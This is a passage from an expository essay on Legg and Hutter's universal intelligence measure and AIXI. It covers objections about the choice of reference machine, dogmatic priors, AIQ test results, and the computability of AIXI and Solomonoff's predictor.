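Legg and Hutter reason that the program with the longer memory can adapt to anything the other can. But it must keep records on more combinations, so it may learn simple patterns more slowly and earn less reward as a result. Their ranking is plausible, though this argument doesn't prove it.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Υ is the reward an agent can expect when it is placed in an environment picked at random, with the weights as probabilities, and isn't told which environment it is in. (If the weights add up to less than 1, the remaining probability goes to an outcome with zero reward.) AIXI is the agent that maximises this expected reward, so it has the highest Υ of any agent.

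In every cycle, AIXI

1. multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that the environment would have produced everything observed so far, given the actions taken,
2. considers every plan for responding to whatever might happen next, and works out the plan's expected future reward across all environments, using the products from step 1 as weights, and
3. takes the first action of the best plan.

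No computer can carry out these steps in full, but they can be done by hand for the three environments in the example. Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions, one leading to A's rewards and the other to B's. Dividing the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 by their sum gives the environments probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A's action has an expected reward of 0.60 and B's has 0.57, so the agent would choose A's.

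Now suppose that before choosing, the agent observes something that has probability 0.1 in environment 1 and 0.8 in each of the others. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probabilities become 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. A's action now has an expected reward of 0.30 and B's has 0.74, so the agent chooses B's.

Hutter defined AIXI first, then used its equations to rank agents, and Legg and Hutter derived Υ from that ranking. AIXI's top place on the scale is therefore not independent evidence that it is intelligent. Someone who doubts that Υ measures intelligence has the same reason to doubt that AIXI is the most intelligent agent.

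The agent with the highest average score does not necessarily do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says "Yes" and keeps it if the player says "No", but he will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth. An intelligent player will have learned to say "Yes" by then, whereas a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive. Prior knowledge can also outweigh intelligence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that Google's self-driving system would be a safer driver than AIXI because it starts with knowledge about Earth, though it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

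### Superintelligence as a score above the human one

On this scale, a superintelligence is an agent that scores higher than humans. Its score can't exceed AIXI's, which is a fixed number below 1 once we choose the reference machine.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses games to explain how intelligence could have a ceiling. In a world containing only noughts and crosses, nobody can do better than a player who never loses, however fast their computer is. Chess also has a best strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end takes far too much computation. Programs can keep getting closer to it without reaching it. Hutter thinks the same may be true of Υ, so that machines could keep improving while their scores rise by less and less.

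If I is a score with a maximum of 1, the rescaled score 1/(1 − I) grows without limit as I approaches 1. Hutter doesn't think this would be a real explosion of intelligence, because changing the scale doesn't change how the programs play chess. But he allows that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference in Υ might determine which survives.

Machines may also stop improving well before this ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) criticises the assumption that self-improvement would end only at the limits of intelligence, and adds that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

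Nobody knows the human score. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but suggest that people may not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. Hutter doubts that people are near the maximum score but can't rule it out. If they were, a superintelligence could score only slightly higher than us. The human score also needs a more exact definition, because a baby and a mathematician would act differently in the same environment.

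Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to be better than people in practically every field, and an agent can score higher than people without meeting that requirement. If B in the example were a human, A would count as superintelligent by score alone, despite earning only a quarter as much as B in two of the three environments.

### How the measure differs from Burgin's ranking

| | Burgin's ranking | Universal intelligence |
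|---|---|---|
| Result | An order by inclusion, with many incomparable pairs | One number for each agent |
| Success | The right answer on every instance | Any amount of reward from 0 to 1 |
| What it tests | What a system can compute, given the right program | How well an agent learns and acts in an unknown environment |
| Tasks | A set of problems P that we choose | All computable environments that keep to the reward limit |
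| Weights | None | 2^(−K(μ)) |

To compare A and B in Burgin's way, we would first have to decide how much reward counts as solving an environment. If the threshold is 0.75, A solves only environment 1, and B solves only environments 2 and 3. Neither set contains the other, so the agents are incomparable. If solving means earning the full reward, neither agent solves anything, and they are equal. A scores higher on Υ, but only because of the weights.

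Burgin's standard is strict, so a primality test fails if it gets even one number in a trillion wrong. In an environment that rewards correct answers, the same mistake would usually have almost no effect on the total reward.

The two approaches also give different ratings to a universal Turing machine that has no program yet. Burgin ranks it with the most powerful Turing machines because someone could supply the right program. In Legg and Hutter's test nobody supplies one, so a machine that does nothing without a program gets only the rewards that environments give for doing nothing. Installing a learning program raises its score but not its rank. Making the computer faster changes neither, provided that the program still takes the same actions, because the environment waits for each action.

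Burgin's higher ranks depend on abilities that the universal intelligence measure cannot test directly. A computable environment can check an agent's answer about whether a program halts by simulating the program and rewarding a "yes" if the simulation stops. But no program can confirm every correct "no". Legg and Hutter write that if physicists ever found an uncomputable process, it might be possible to base a new version of the measure on a stronger model of computation.

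The choice of tasks matters most when we judge people. Burgin can adjust the problem set P to a person's surroundings, but he has to decide which problems to include. Υ uses the same weights wherever a person lives, and it gives the most weight to environments with short programs, whether or not anything like them exists on Earth. A talent for reading faces or finding food raises the score only through environments that reward it.

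## Objections to the Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter weight each environment by the length of its shortest program on a reference machine. Their definition does not specify which machine, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two agents.

In the example with three environments, agent A scored 0.525 and agent B scored 0.500. Suppose a second machine needs one bit for environment 3 but three bits for environment 1.

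| Environment | Complexity on the second machine | Weight | Value for agent A | Value for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.2625 | 0.650 |

The agents behave exactly as before, but B now scores more than twice as much as A.

The invariance theorem limits how much a change of universal machine can alter the weights. Any universal machine can run another's programs with an interpreter of fixed length placed in front of them. If the interpreters in both directions have at most c bits, no complexity changes by more than c bits, and no weight changes by more than a factor of 2ᶜ. A factor of 4 was enough to reverse the ranking in the example, and an interpreter of 100 bits allows a factor of about 10³⁰.

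Such a constant does little harm in prediction. A program that uses weights of this kind to predict a computable sequence of 0s and 1s makes a limited number of mistakes, and changing the machine adds only a limited number more. A predictor still sees the next symbol after a mistake, but one bad action by an agent can cut off all later reward. As Jan Leike explained in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

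### How a bad choice of machine misleads AIXI

Leike and Hutter studied how much the choice of universal Turing machine can distort the measure. Their version discounts later rewards on a fixed schedule. It also allows any positive weights on environments that add up to at most 1 and can be approximated from below by a program. An adversary can produce such weights by choosing the machine, provided that every program for an environment counts towards its weight, not just the shortest.

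Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. Let π be any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as "always do nothing", and let ε be a small positive number.

1. Define a new environment that behaves like the average of all the original ones, using their original weights, for as long as the agent follows π. From the first time the agent departs from π, it pays 0 forever.
2. Give this environment a weight of 1/2, and multiply all the original weights by ε/2.

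The theorem is that AIXI with the new weights takes π's next action whenever it has followed π so far and the original weights give π an expected future reward above ε. While AIXI follows π, the new environment and the original average make the same predictions, so no observation can change the odds between them, which stay at 1 to ε. If AIXI deviated from π, it would expect a future reward of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. With ε = 0.01, an expected future reward of 0.011 from π is enough to keep AIXI from trying anything else.

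Several results about scores follow. For any ε above 0:

- Whatever weights we use for scoring, there are other weights such that an AIXI using them scores within ε of the lowest possible score.
- For any given AIXI, there are scoring weights on which it gets at most ε while other agents get at least 1 − ε. These weights favour an environment that pays 0 forever after AIXI's first action and 1 forever after any other first action.
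- For any computable policy, there are scoring weights on which it comes within ε of the highest possible score. One such policy is to do nothing.

If rewards count only up to some fixed cycle m, there is even a machine on which all policies have the same score. It treats the first m bits of each program as instructions to switch the agent's actions or leave them unchanged. Because every combination of switches is equally likely, the agent's actions don't affect its expected reward.

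A dogmatic AIXI can do worse than chance at simple tasks. Leike and Hutter consider a policy that predicts one bit in three correctly. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy also gets a third of the bits right, whereas tossing a coin gets half. This doesn't happen to an AIXI that maximizes only its next reward, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

These theorems show that each absurd result follows from some choice of machine, but not that the machines people would actually choose produce absurd rankings. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but we can't exclude such machines without knowing what makes a machine natural.

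### Proposals for a natural machine

In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a natural way to weight universal machines. In his scheme, one universal machine simulates another with a probability that depends on the length of the interpreter, so machines that are easy to simulate come up more often. The long-run frequencies would give the weights if they were stable, but Müller proved that no such stable frequencies exist.

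Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that we would then have to choose the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that a limit on interpreter length would have to be strict to exclude some dogmatic machines. A dogmatic machine can run the standard machine's programs using about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is only 10 bits for ε = 0.001. In the other direction, the interpreter must include a program for the policy, but that program is very short for a policy such as "always do nothing".

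We could also choose a machine to suit our purpose. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would give more weight to logical rules. A very simple machine would give more weight to small abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. A complex machine could have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, so that likely environments resembled real ones. This would make the score more relevant to us, but it would lose much of the independence from human concerns that Legg and Hutter wanted.

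Legg and Hutter's best defence is to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness expect very powerful agents such as AIXI to score highly on any machine after such practice, but they accept that the choice of machine matters for more limited agents. These agents include people and every existing program. Practice would not help a dogmatic AIXI either, because it would follow the same policy while practising.

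*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on superintelligence that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, acknowledges that the choice of machine may matter in practice, though theorists often consider it irrelevant in the limit. One remedy it suggests is to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor on it. The data would then partly determine the weights. The report also says that it does not use the Legg-Hutter score literally, only as a formal basis for an informal idea of superintelligence.

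### Why equal weights do not help

Giving all environments the same weight could avoid the choice of machine, but this is possible only if the number of environments is finite. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, adapted the measure to finite state machines and proved a "no free lunch" result for the finite version. With equal weights, no agent does better than any other on average.

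For example, suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and gets a reward of 0 or 1 after each choice. An environment is a table of six rewards, two for the possible first choices and four for the possible pairs of choices, so there are 64 possible tables. Whatever the agent chooses first, half the tables give a reward of 1. Suppose it chooses left and gets 1. Among the tables that remain possible, choosing left again gives 1 in half, and so does switching to right, so the first reward doesn't help the agent make its second choice. Every agent's total reward averages 1 across the 64 tables, even one that tries to minimize its reward.

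Learning only helps if the past is a guide to the future, and in most possible environments it isn't. A measure that ranks agents at all must therefore favour some environments over others. This weakens the complaint that Legg and Hutter's weights are biased, but it doesn't justify their particular bias. Hibbard showed that the measure needs a constraint on the universal machine to be unbiased. He later proposed a different measure based on a prediction game, which *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) develops further.

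### Estimating the score by testing agents

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but Legg and Veness describe it as *asymptotically* computable. Estimates can approach the right value without anyone knowing how close they are, as with the output of an inductive Turing machine.

Legg and Veness built a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), that runs an agent in randomly chosen environments. They generate the program for each environment one random symbol at a time until an end marker comes up. Short programs therefore come up more often, so there is no need to calculate any complexities. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled environments.

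Legg and Veness's reference machine runs a version of BF, a programming language with eight instructions, plus one they added that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's actions so far, then writes a reward from −100 to 100 and an observation. They discard a program if it takes more than 1,000 steps in any cycle, since they can't determine in general whether it would ever stop. About 90% of programs finish in time. They run each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores 0.

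They compared six agents, in most cases on 10,000 sampled programs.

| Agent | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how valuable each action is after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives credit to earlier actions that led to a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Does the same as Q(λ), but adjusts its own speed of learning |
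| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as a rough approximation of AIXI |

After 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order shown in the table, with Random at 0 and MC-AIXI at the top. With less time to learn, they scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because its more complex model takes longer to learn. More simulation consistently raised MC-AIXI's score.

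In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský repeated the experiments. In the standard setting, the four agents ranked between Random and MC-AIXI scored much as they had originally. According to an earlier talk on the replication, *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016), their best scores after 100,000 cycles were about 1 point lower than the originals. MC-AIXI's best score was 4.3 points lower, but it still ranked first.

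The talk also reports that MC-AIXI's score depends on its settings. Its average after 100,000 cycles was 47.5 across 840 configurations. Configurations that planned one cycle ahead averaged 39.8, and those that planned two to five cycles ahead averaged 49.5. A low score may therefore reflect a poor choice of settings more than a poor design.

The replication also weakened Legg and Veness's finding that results were qualitatively similar when the machine's tape used 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5. Changing the number of symbols also changes the number of possible actions. Vadinský found that the agents' ranking changed, and that every agent except Freq scored lower when there were more actions. He suggests that the agents' settings may have been tuned too closely to five symbols. Legg and Veness had hoped that a simple, natural machine would give sensible results, but acknowledged that testing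 a single machine provided only one data point.

In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) later used the test to compare two deep-learning agents with classical Q-learning. All three reached similar maximum scores given enough training, but their scores differed greatly when training was short.

### Hernández-Orallo's tests

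In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced an earlier test of this kind, the C-test, in which the subject has to work out the pattern in a sequence of symbols. The sequences are graded by their complexity on a simple three-register machine, so each question has a known difficulty, unlike those in AIQ. But finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program took over two trillion program runs. Legg and Veness consider the C-test incomplete because the subject only observes and never has to explore. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) returns to the C-test, using large language models as the point of reference.

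In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an interactive test for any kind of subject, however fast or slow. The examiner can stop the test at any time and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test lasts. Legg and Veness adopted their idea that random behaviour should score 0.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave a simplified interactive test to people and a basic Q-learning program. The environments had three, six or nine states, with random connections between them, and rewards that moved along a fixed path. People did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit people. If so, an agent could beat people on a test like this without being superintelligent in any ordinary sense.

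### Do simple environments count for too much?

An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe than another gets only about 10⁻³⁰ of its weight. In Legg and Veness's sample of BF programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer. They found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, while many with 30 seemed incomprehensible to them.

The best reply is that complex environments can matter as a group even though each one has a tiny weight. For example, some environments repeat a pattern of k bits and reward the agent for predicting the next bit. A program for such an environment needs k bits for the pattern, about 2 log₂ k bits for its length and a fixed number c for everything else. There are 2ᵏ patterns, so together these environments have a weight of at least about 2⁻ᶜ/k². For k = 1,000, the group's weight is at least about a millionth of 2⁻ᶜ, while a single environment's weight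 may be only about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ times 2⁻ᶜ. An agent with enough memory to notice any repetition can collect rewards across the whole group.

This reply works for general abilities such as memory. It doesn't help an agent whose skill is confined to one complicated environment, and Legg and Hutter would not want it to. But people care most about one complicated environment, the world they live in. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the measure to tasks of current or future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also mention giving the interesting tasks more weight instead. Either way, somebody would have to decide which tasks are interesting.

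*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) raises the broader objection that any such weights assume we can compare different environments on a single scale. In the example, the formula counts an extra 0.5 reward for A in environment 1 the same as an extra 1 in environment 2. Someone who thinks the two environments test different kinds of intelligence can reject any such equivalence, whichever reference machine is used.

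Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that simplicity is a property of how we write a rule down, whereas success in new cases depends on what the rule does. He wants to replace simplicity altogether and choose the *weakest* rule that fits the known cases, meaning the one that excludes the least.

*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) proves that a weaker rule, meaning one that permits more outputs, is more likely to keep working. Suppose there are ten possible outputs the learner has not yet encountered, and every set of them is equally likely to be the set of correct outputs. A rule continues to work if it permits all the outputs in that set. If it permits seven of the ten, its chance of success is 2⁷/2¹⁰, or 1 in 8. If it permits only four, the chance is 1 in 64. The proof is sound, but it assumes that all sets are equally likely and that the list of possible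 outputs is fixed and finite. Changing the list can change which rule is weakest, so the choice of list raises a difficulty much like the choice of reference machine.

### Time and energy

Legg and Hutter's measure ignores speed, so an agent that needs a trillion years for each action can score as high as a fast one. Some theorists consider working with limited resources essential to intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

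A simple reply is to compare only agents that stay within the same limit on computation, for example one second per action on a given computer. This doesn't require changing the formula, but the result depends on the computer, so we lose an absolute scale for comparing a person with any machine.

Other proposals include resource use in the score. Ben Goertzel suggested in 2010 adjusting an agent's intelligence for the computing resources it uses. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) measures energy instead, and replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks, which makes the score practical to compute.

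A ratio of resource use to intelligence can be misleading by itself. Suppose one system scores 0.6 using 20 watts and another scores 0.9 using 900 watts, which is about 33 and 1,000 watts per unit of intelligence. A device that scores 0.1 by doing almost nothing, and uses 0.1 watts, needs only 1 watt per unit and ranks above both. Reporting the score and the resource use separately avoids this, but leaves some systems unranked.

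### Goals as limited rewards

Legg and Veness think that almost any problem, including writing an award-winning novel, can fit Legg and Hutter's format of limited rewards with a little imagination. But when a goal has no natural maximum, we have to compress the results to fit the limit, and how we do that can affect which agent scores highest.

Suppose the goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. A cautious agent always proves one, while a bold agent has an equal chance of proving three or none, so it averages 1.5. If the reward for n theorems is n/(n + 1), the cautious agent gets 0.5 and the bold one averages 0.375. If the reward is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, the cautious agent gets 0.01 and the bold one averages almost 0.015.

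Legg and Hutter can reply that their sum includes environments with both reward rules, so it doesn't depend on either one alone. Removing the limit on total reward would be worse, because a single environment with an infinite expected reward could outweigh all the rest. But the sum gives the two rules different weights, which again depend on the reference machine.

The measure also assumes that the agent is trying to maximise the reward. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because reversing the rewards turns an agent that maximises them into one that minimises them. A chess program that always finds the quickest way to lose would need as much skill as one that plays to win, yet would get a low score. Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent pursues the goal we give it, which is reasonable for a machine built to follow instructions but less suitable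 for an agent with its own aims.

Goertzel's version of the measure adds up results over goals as well as environments, which requires a second set of weights. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats Legg-Hutter intelligence as one aspect of a broader ability to produce new examples of a concept. For Legg-Hutter intelligence, the concept is behaviour that earns the most reward in a given environment.

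### Agents that are part of their environment

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent is a fixed rule π that only exchanges symbols with the environment. An environment can simulate the agent's death by giving no reward from then on. But it can't simulate a head injury that makes the agent reason less well, or an upgrade to its memory, because nothing the environment does can alter π. If we instead treated the agent's brain or computer as part of the environment and let π stand only for its initial program, π would no longer determine what the agent did once the hardware changed.

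Bennett makes a related objection in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023). Software's behavior depends on the hardware that runs it, so he thinks claims about the intelligence of software alone can't be objective. He describes agents as parts of their environment from the beginning.

AIXI also can't consider an environment that contains itself or a similar agent, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues report that Alexander Meulemans and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by extending the theory to agents that are embedded in their environment and can reason about other universal agents. The extension gives the ideal agent a more realistic view of its situation, but Legg and Hutter's formula still scores a fixed policy that the environment cannot change.

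## Whether any machine could be the most intelligent agent

AIXI has the highest universal intelligence of any agent, but no computer can run it. Among the programs that computers can run, there is no best one. The reason is easiest to see with predictors, which are programs that only guess the next bit of a sequence.

### Every predictor has a sequence it always gets wrong

A predictor reads the bits so far, prints 0 or 1 as its guess for the next bit, and halts. For any predictor p, we can generate a sequence by running p at each step and making the next bit the opposite of its guess. The sequence is computable because p always halts, but p gets every bit wrong.

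For example, suppose a predictor guesses the commoner bit so far, and 0 on ties.

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A trivial rule predicts it perfectly by guessing 1 first and then the opposite of the last bit. But that rule is wrong at every step on the sequence 0, 0, 0 and so on, which the first predictor gets entirely right.

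*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) defines a predictor as learning a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point onwards. By this standard, we can improve on any computable predictor p. Let z be a computable sequence that p does not learn. A new predictor can guess the next bit of z for as long as the data match z, and copy p after the first mismatch. It learns z and every sequence that p learns, so a ranking like Burgin's has no highest computable predictor.

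Guessing at random doesn't solve the problem, because another program can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess 0 or 1 at each step and output the less likely bit. The predictor then does no better than it would by tossing a coin.

The same method applies to agents. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not computable for any reference machine. Suppose a program always chose an action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI does. Some computable environment would simulate the program, give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent acted as the program does, and give a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviated. In this environment the program would receive no reward, and the reward it could expect from continuing as before would shrink towards 0. But the environment has some positive weight w, and everything the program observes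 is consistent with it, so the expected reward from deviating would stay at w or more. The program would therefore eventually choose an action with a lower expected reward than deviating, contrary to the assumption.

Programs can still get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter discount future rewards, so for any ε > 0, the rewards after some distant cycle add at most ε to the score. AIXI's choices up to that cycle fit in a finite table, and a program that looks them up scores within ε of AIXI. No program equals AIXI's score, but some come arbitrarily close, so for any program there is another that scores higher.

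If we limit programs to a million bits, there are only finitely many of them, so at least one has the highest score. We may have no way to find out which one, and some longer program beats it.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

The sequence that defeats a predictor is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. A program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and reversing each guess, which adds only a fixed number of bits, c. A predictor of k bits therefore fails on some sequence of complexity at most k + c. To learn every sequence of complexity up to n, a predictor needs more than n − c bits. Those bits may be stored knowledge or intricate code, since Kolmogorov complexity includes both.

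Legg also shows that slightly more than n bits are enough. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict bit k + 1, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then picks one whose first k bits match the data and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever reach k + 1 bits, and of these only the ones that generate the right sequence still match the data.

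Beyond some value of n, nobody can prove that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Suppose a system of axioms that proves no false statements could prove this of some predictor for a large n. A program could then search through all proofs until it found such a proof, and print the predictor. The program needs only the axioms and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. The predictor would therefore have a description far shorter than n bits, which is impossible for a predictor this powerful. For reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, Legg estimates that such proofs stop at an n of around 1,000.

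We can prove from the axioms that the predictor that stores h works if h is right, but for large n we cannot prove which h is right. So there are powerful predictors that we could build by luck or experiment but never prove to be powerful. Legg extends both results to agents that seek rewards, because these agents have to predict the consequences of their actions.

These limits matter less for sequences that a computer could generate in a reasonable time. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose program prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps. Given n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first whose output matches the given bits to predict the next one. Only sequences that are extremely slow to compute therefore need a complex predictor. However, the short predictor is itself extremely slow. It needs about 5 × 10³⁰ steps to predict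 the 51st bit, or 160,000 years at a billion billion steps a second.

### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor escapes these limits because it is not computable. It uses a universal Turing machine whose input is an endless series of coin tosses. The probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers the programs p whose output begins with x. M is called Solomonoff's prior. To predict the next bit, we need its conditional form. The probability that 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

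Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* gives a bound on this predictor's error. If the data come from a probability distribution that takes k bits to describe, the expected sum of squared errors in its predicted probabilities is at most about 0.35k. With k = 1,000, we can expect an error of 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 bits, however long the sequence. No computable predictor can match this guarantee, because its error is at least 0.5 at every step on the sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts.

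Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, locate both forms in the arithmetical hierarchy. The prior itself is Σ1. We can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight to the total once we see that its output begins with x. The total only rises, so if M(x) exceeds some number q, we eventually find out.

The conditional form is Δ2, because a ratio of two rising totals can move in either direction. Suppose the search finds these weights:

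| Stage | Total for x | Total for x followed by 1 | Estimated probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

The estimates converge to the right value, but we cannot compute how far away they still are.

### Where AIXI stands in the hierarchy

AIXI uses the same kind of prior over environments and adds planning. How far this takes AIXI beyond ordinary computation depends on what happens when an environment ends. Some programs stop producing output after finitely many cycles, and no general method can identify them all.

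Hutter's original *iterative* definition of value for an unlimited future counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. The *recursive* definition counts every reward the agent receives. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and leads to an endless future with no further rewards. An agent that knows this chooses the 0.01 under the iterative definition and the 1 under the recursive definition.

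Leike and Hutter's upper bounds are:

| Agent, with discounted rewards | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative value | Δ4 | Δ3 |
| AIXI, recursive value | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| Agent that knows its environment, if the environment is computable and never ends | Δ2 | Δ1 |

The exactly optimal agents are one level higher because of ties. If two actions have the same value, their estimates may keep overtaking each other forever, and a machine that always prints the action with the higher estimate never settles on one. Either action would be optimal, but to follow a rule such as "in a tie, take the first action", the machine has to find out whether there is a tie.

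A near-optimal agent can ignore ties by keeping its current choice until the estimate for another action is better by more than a small margin. Since the estimates converge, it switches only finitely often. If the margin starts small enough and halves in each cycle, the total loss stays below ε.

The abstract of *On the Computability of AIXI* states without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable. The paper proves this only for the iterative definition with discounting, and only for a specially built reference machine. That machine gives a large weight to an environment in which certain observations encode a question about a program. One action then gives a reward of 1/2 at every step forever. The other starts running the program on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and gives a reward of 1 each time a run halts. If a run never halts, the environment ends at that point.

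Under the iterative definition, the second action is worth 1 if the program halts on every input and 0 otherwise. AIXI's choice therefore reveals whether the program halts on every input, which no first-order inductive Turing machine can determine. Even a near-optimal agent has to choose correctly, because the two actions differ in value by at least 1/8. The recursive definition also counts rewards from before the environment ends, so the second action may be better even if the program eventually fails to halt on some input.

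Leike's later thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses the recursive definition, so its upper bounds are Δ3 for exact AIXI and Δ2 for a near-optimal version.

### A near-optimal AIXI on an inductive Turing machine

These results connect Legg and Hutter's approach with Burgin's. First-order inductive Turing machines solve exactly the problems in Δ2, so one of them can work out what a near-optimal recursive AIXI does after any history. The machine prints an action, revises it as its estimates improve, and eventually stops changing it.

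Whether an ordinary Turing machine could do the same depends on what "near-optimal" means. A finite table can come within ε of AIXI's score at the start, but Leike and Hutter require the agent to stay within ε of optimal after every possible history. For some reference machines, they show that no program can do this with a fixed ε. If the permitted loss shrinks towards 0 as the agent gains experience, every program fails in the environment that rewards departures, whatever the reference machine. An inductive machine can still meet this stricter standard if the permitted loss shrinks at a computable rate.

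Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because it then has an *anytime algorithm*, one that we can stop at any moment for a provisional answer. But an agent has to act, and a chess player can't take back a move when the algorithm later finds a better one. If we give the machine an hour per move, or any other computable deadline, the resulting agent is computable, so it has Turing intelligence and fails in some environment.

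For any given decision, after enough computing time, the action on the anytime algorithm's tape becomes near-optimal and remains near-optimal. An engineer with more computing time therefore has a reason to use it, but no computable rule determines how much is enough for every decision.

Solomonoff thought this was good enough. He compared it to finding a short route through many cities, where we can tell which of two routes is shorter without knowing how much longer either is than the shortest possible route. He considered incomputability "a desirable feature", because only an uncomputable predictor can find every regularity that has a description. To estimate error in practice, he recommended testing predictions on held-back data.

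He is right that people use approximations of this kind all the time, but the comparison with routes works better for the prior than for predictions. Totals for M(x) only rise, so a higher total is always closer to the true value. But in the table of weights, if the search finds nothing after stage 3, the prediction is worse at stage 2 than at stage 1, even though both totals are at least as close to their final values.

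### AIXItl, an agent with limits on time and length

Hutter proposed a computable substitute for AIXI in 2000. AIXItl competes with all programs that have at most l bits and take at most t steps per cycle. Each program must print an action together with an estimate of the reward it expects to earn. AIXItl then

1. searches all proofs up to a chosen length for proofs that a program never overestimates its own expected reward,
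2. keeps the programs of at most l bits for which it finds such a proof,
3. runs each of them for up to t steps in every cycle, and
4. takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

The proofs prevent a bad program from winning by printing a high number. AIXItl's own estimate is therefore at least as high as that of any program it kept, and in this sense Hutter calls it more intelligent than they are. A program that performs well but has no short enough proof is excluded from this comparison.

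AIXItl is a short program, since it needs little more than the numbers t and l and the maximum length of a proof. Like Legg's short predictor, it can be short because it has to match only programs with limited time. After the initial search for proofs, it runs for about t × 2ˡ steps per cycle. It therefore outperforms the programs within the time limit only by exceeding that limit itself, by a factor of about 10³⁰ when l = 100.

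### Agents that can model each other

Other agents may simulate a predictor in order to prove it wrong, which sources of ordinary data rarely do. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who can run the opponent's program wins every round. If both players try this, each simulation contains a simulation of the other player, and neither program ever finishes.

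AIXI has a related difficulty, since the environments it considers cannot contain AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the simple remedy of using one universal prior for actions and observations together. They found that this can fail even when the reward just copies the agent's last action. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the predicted probability that the next reward will match the action never settles near 1. They do not know whether their agent would ever choose such actions.

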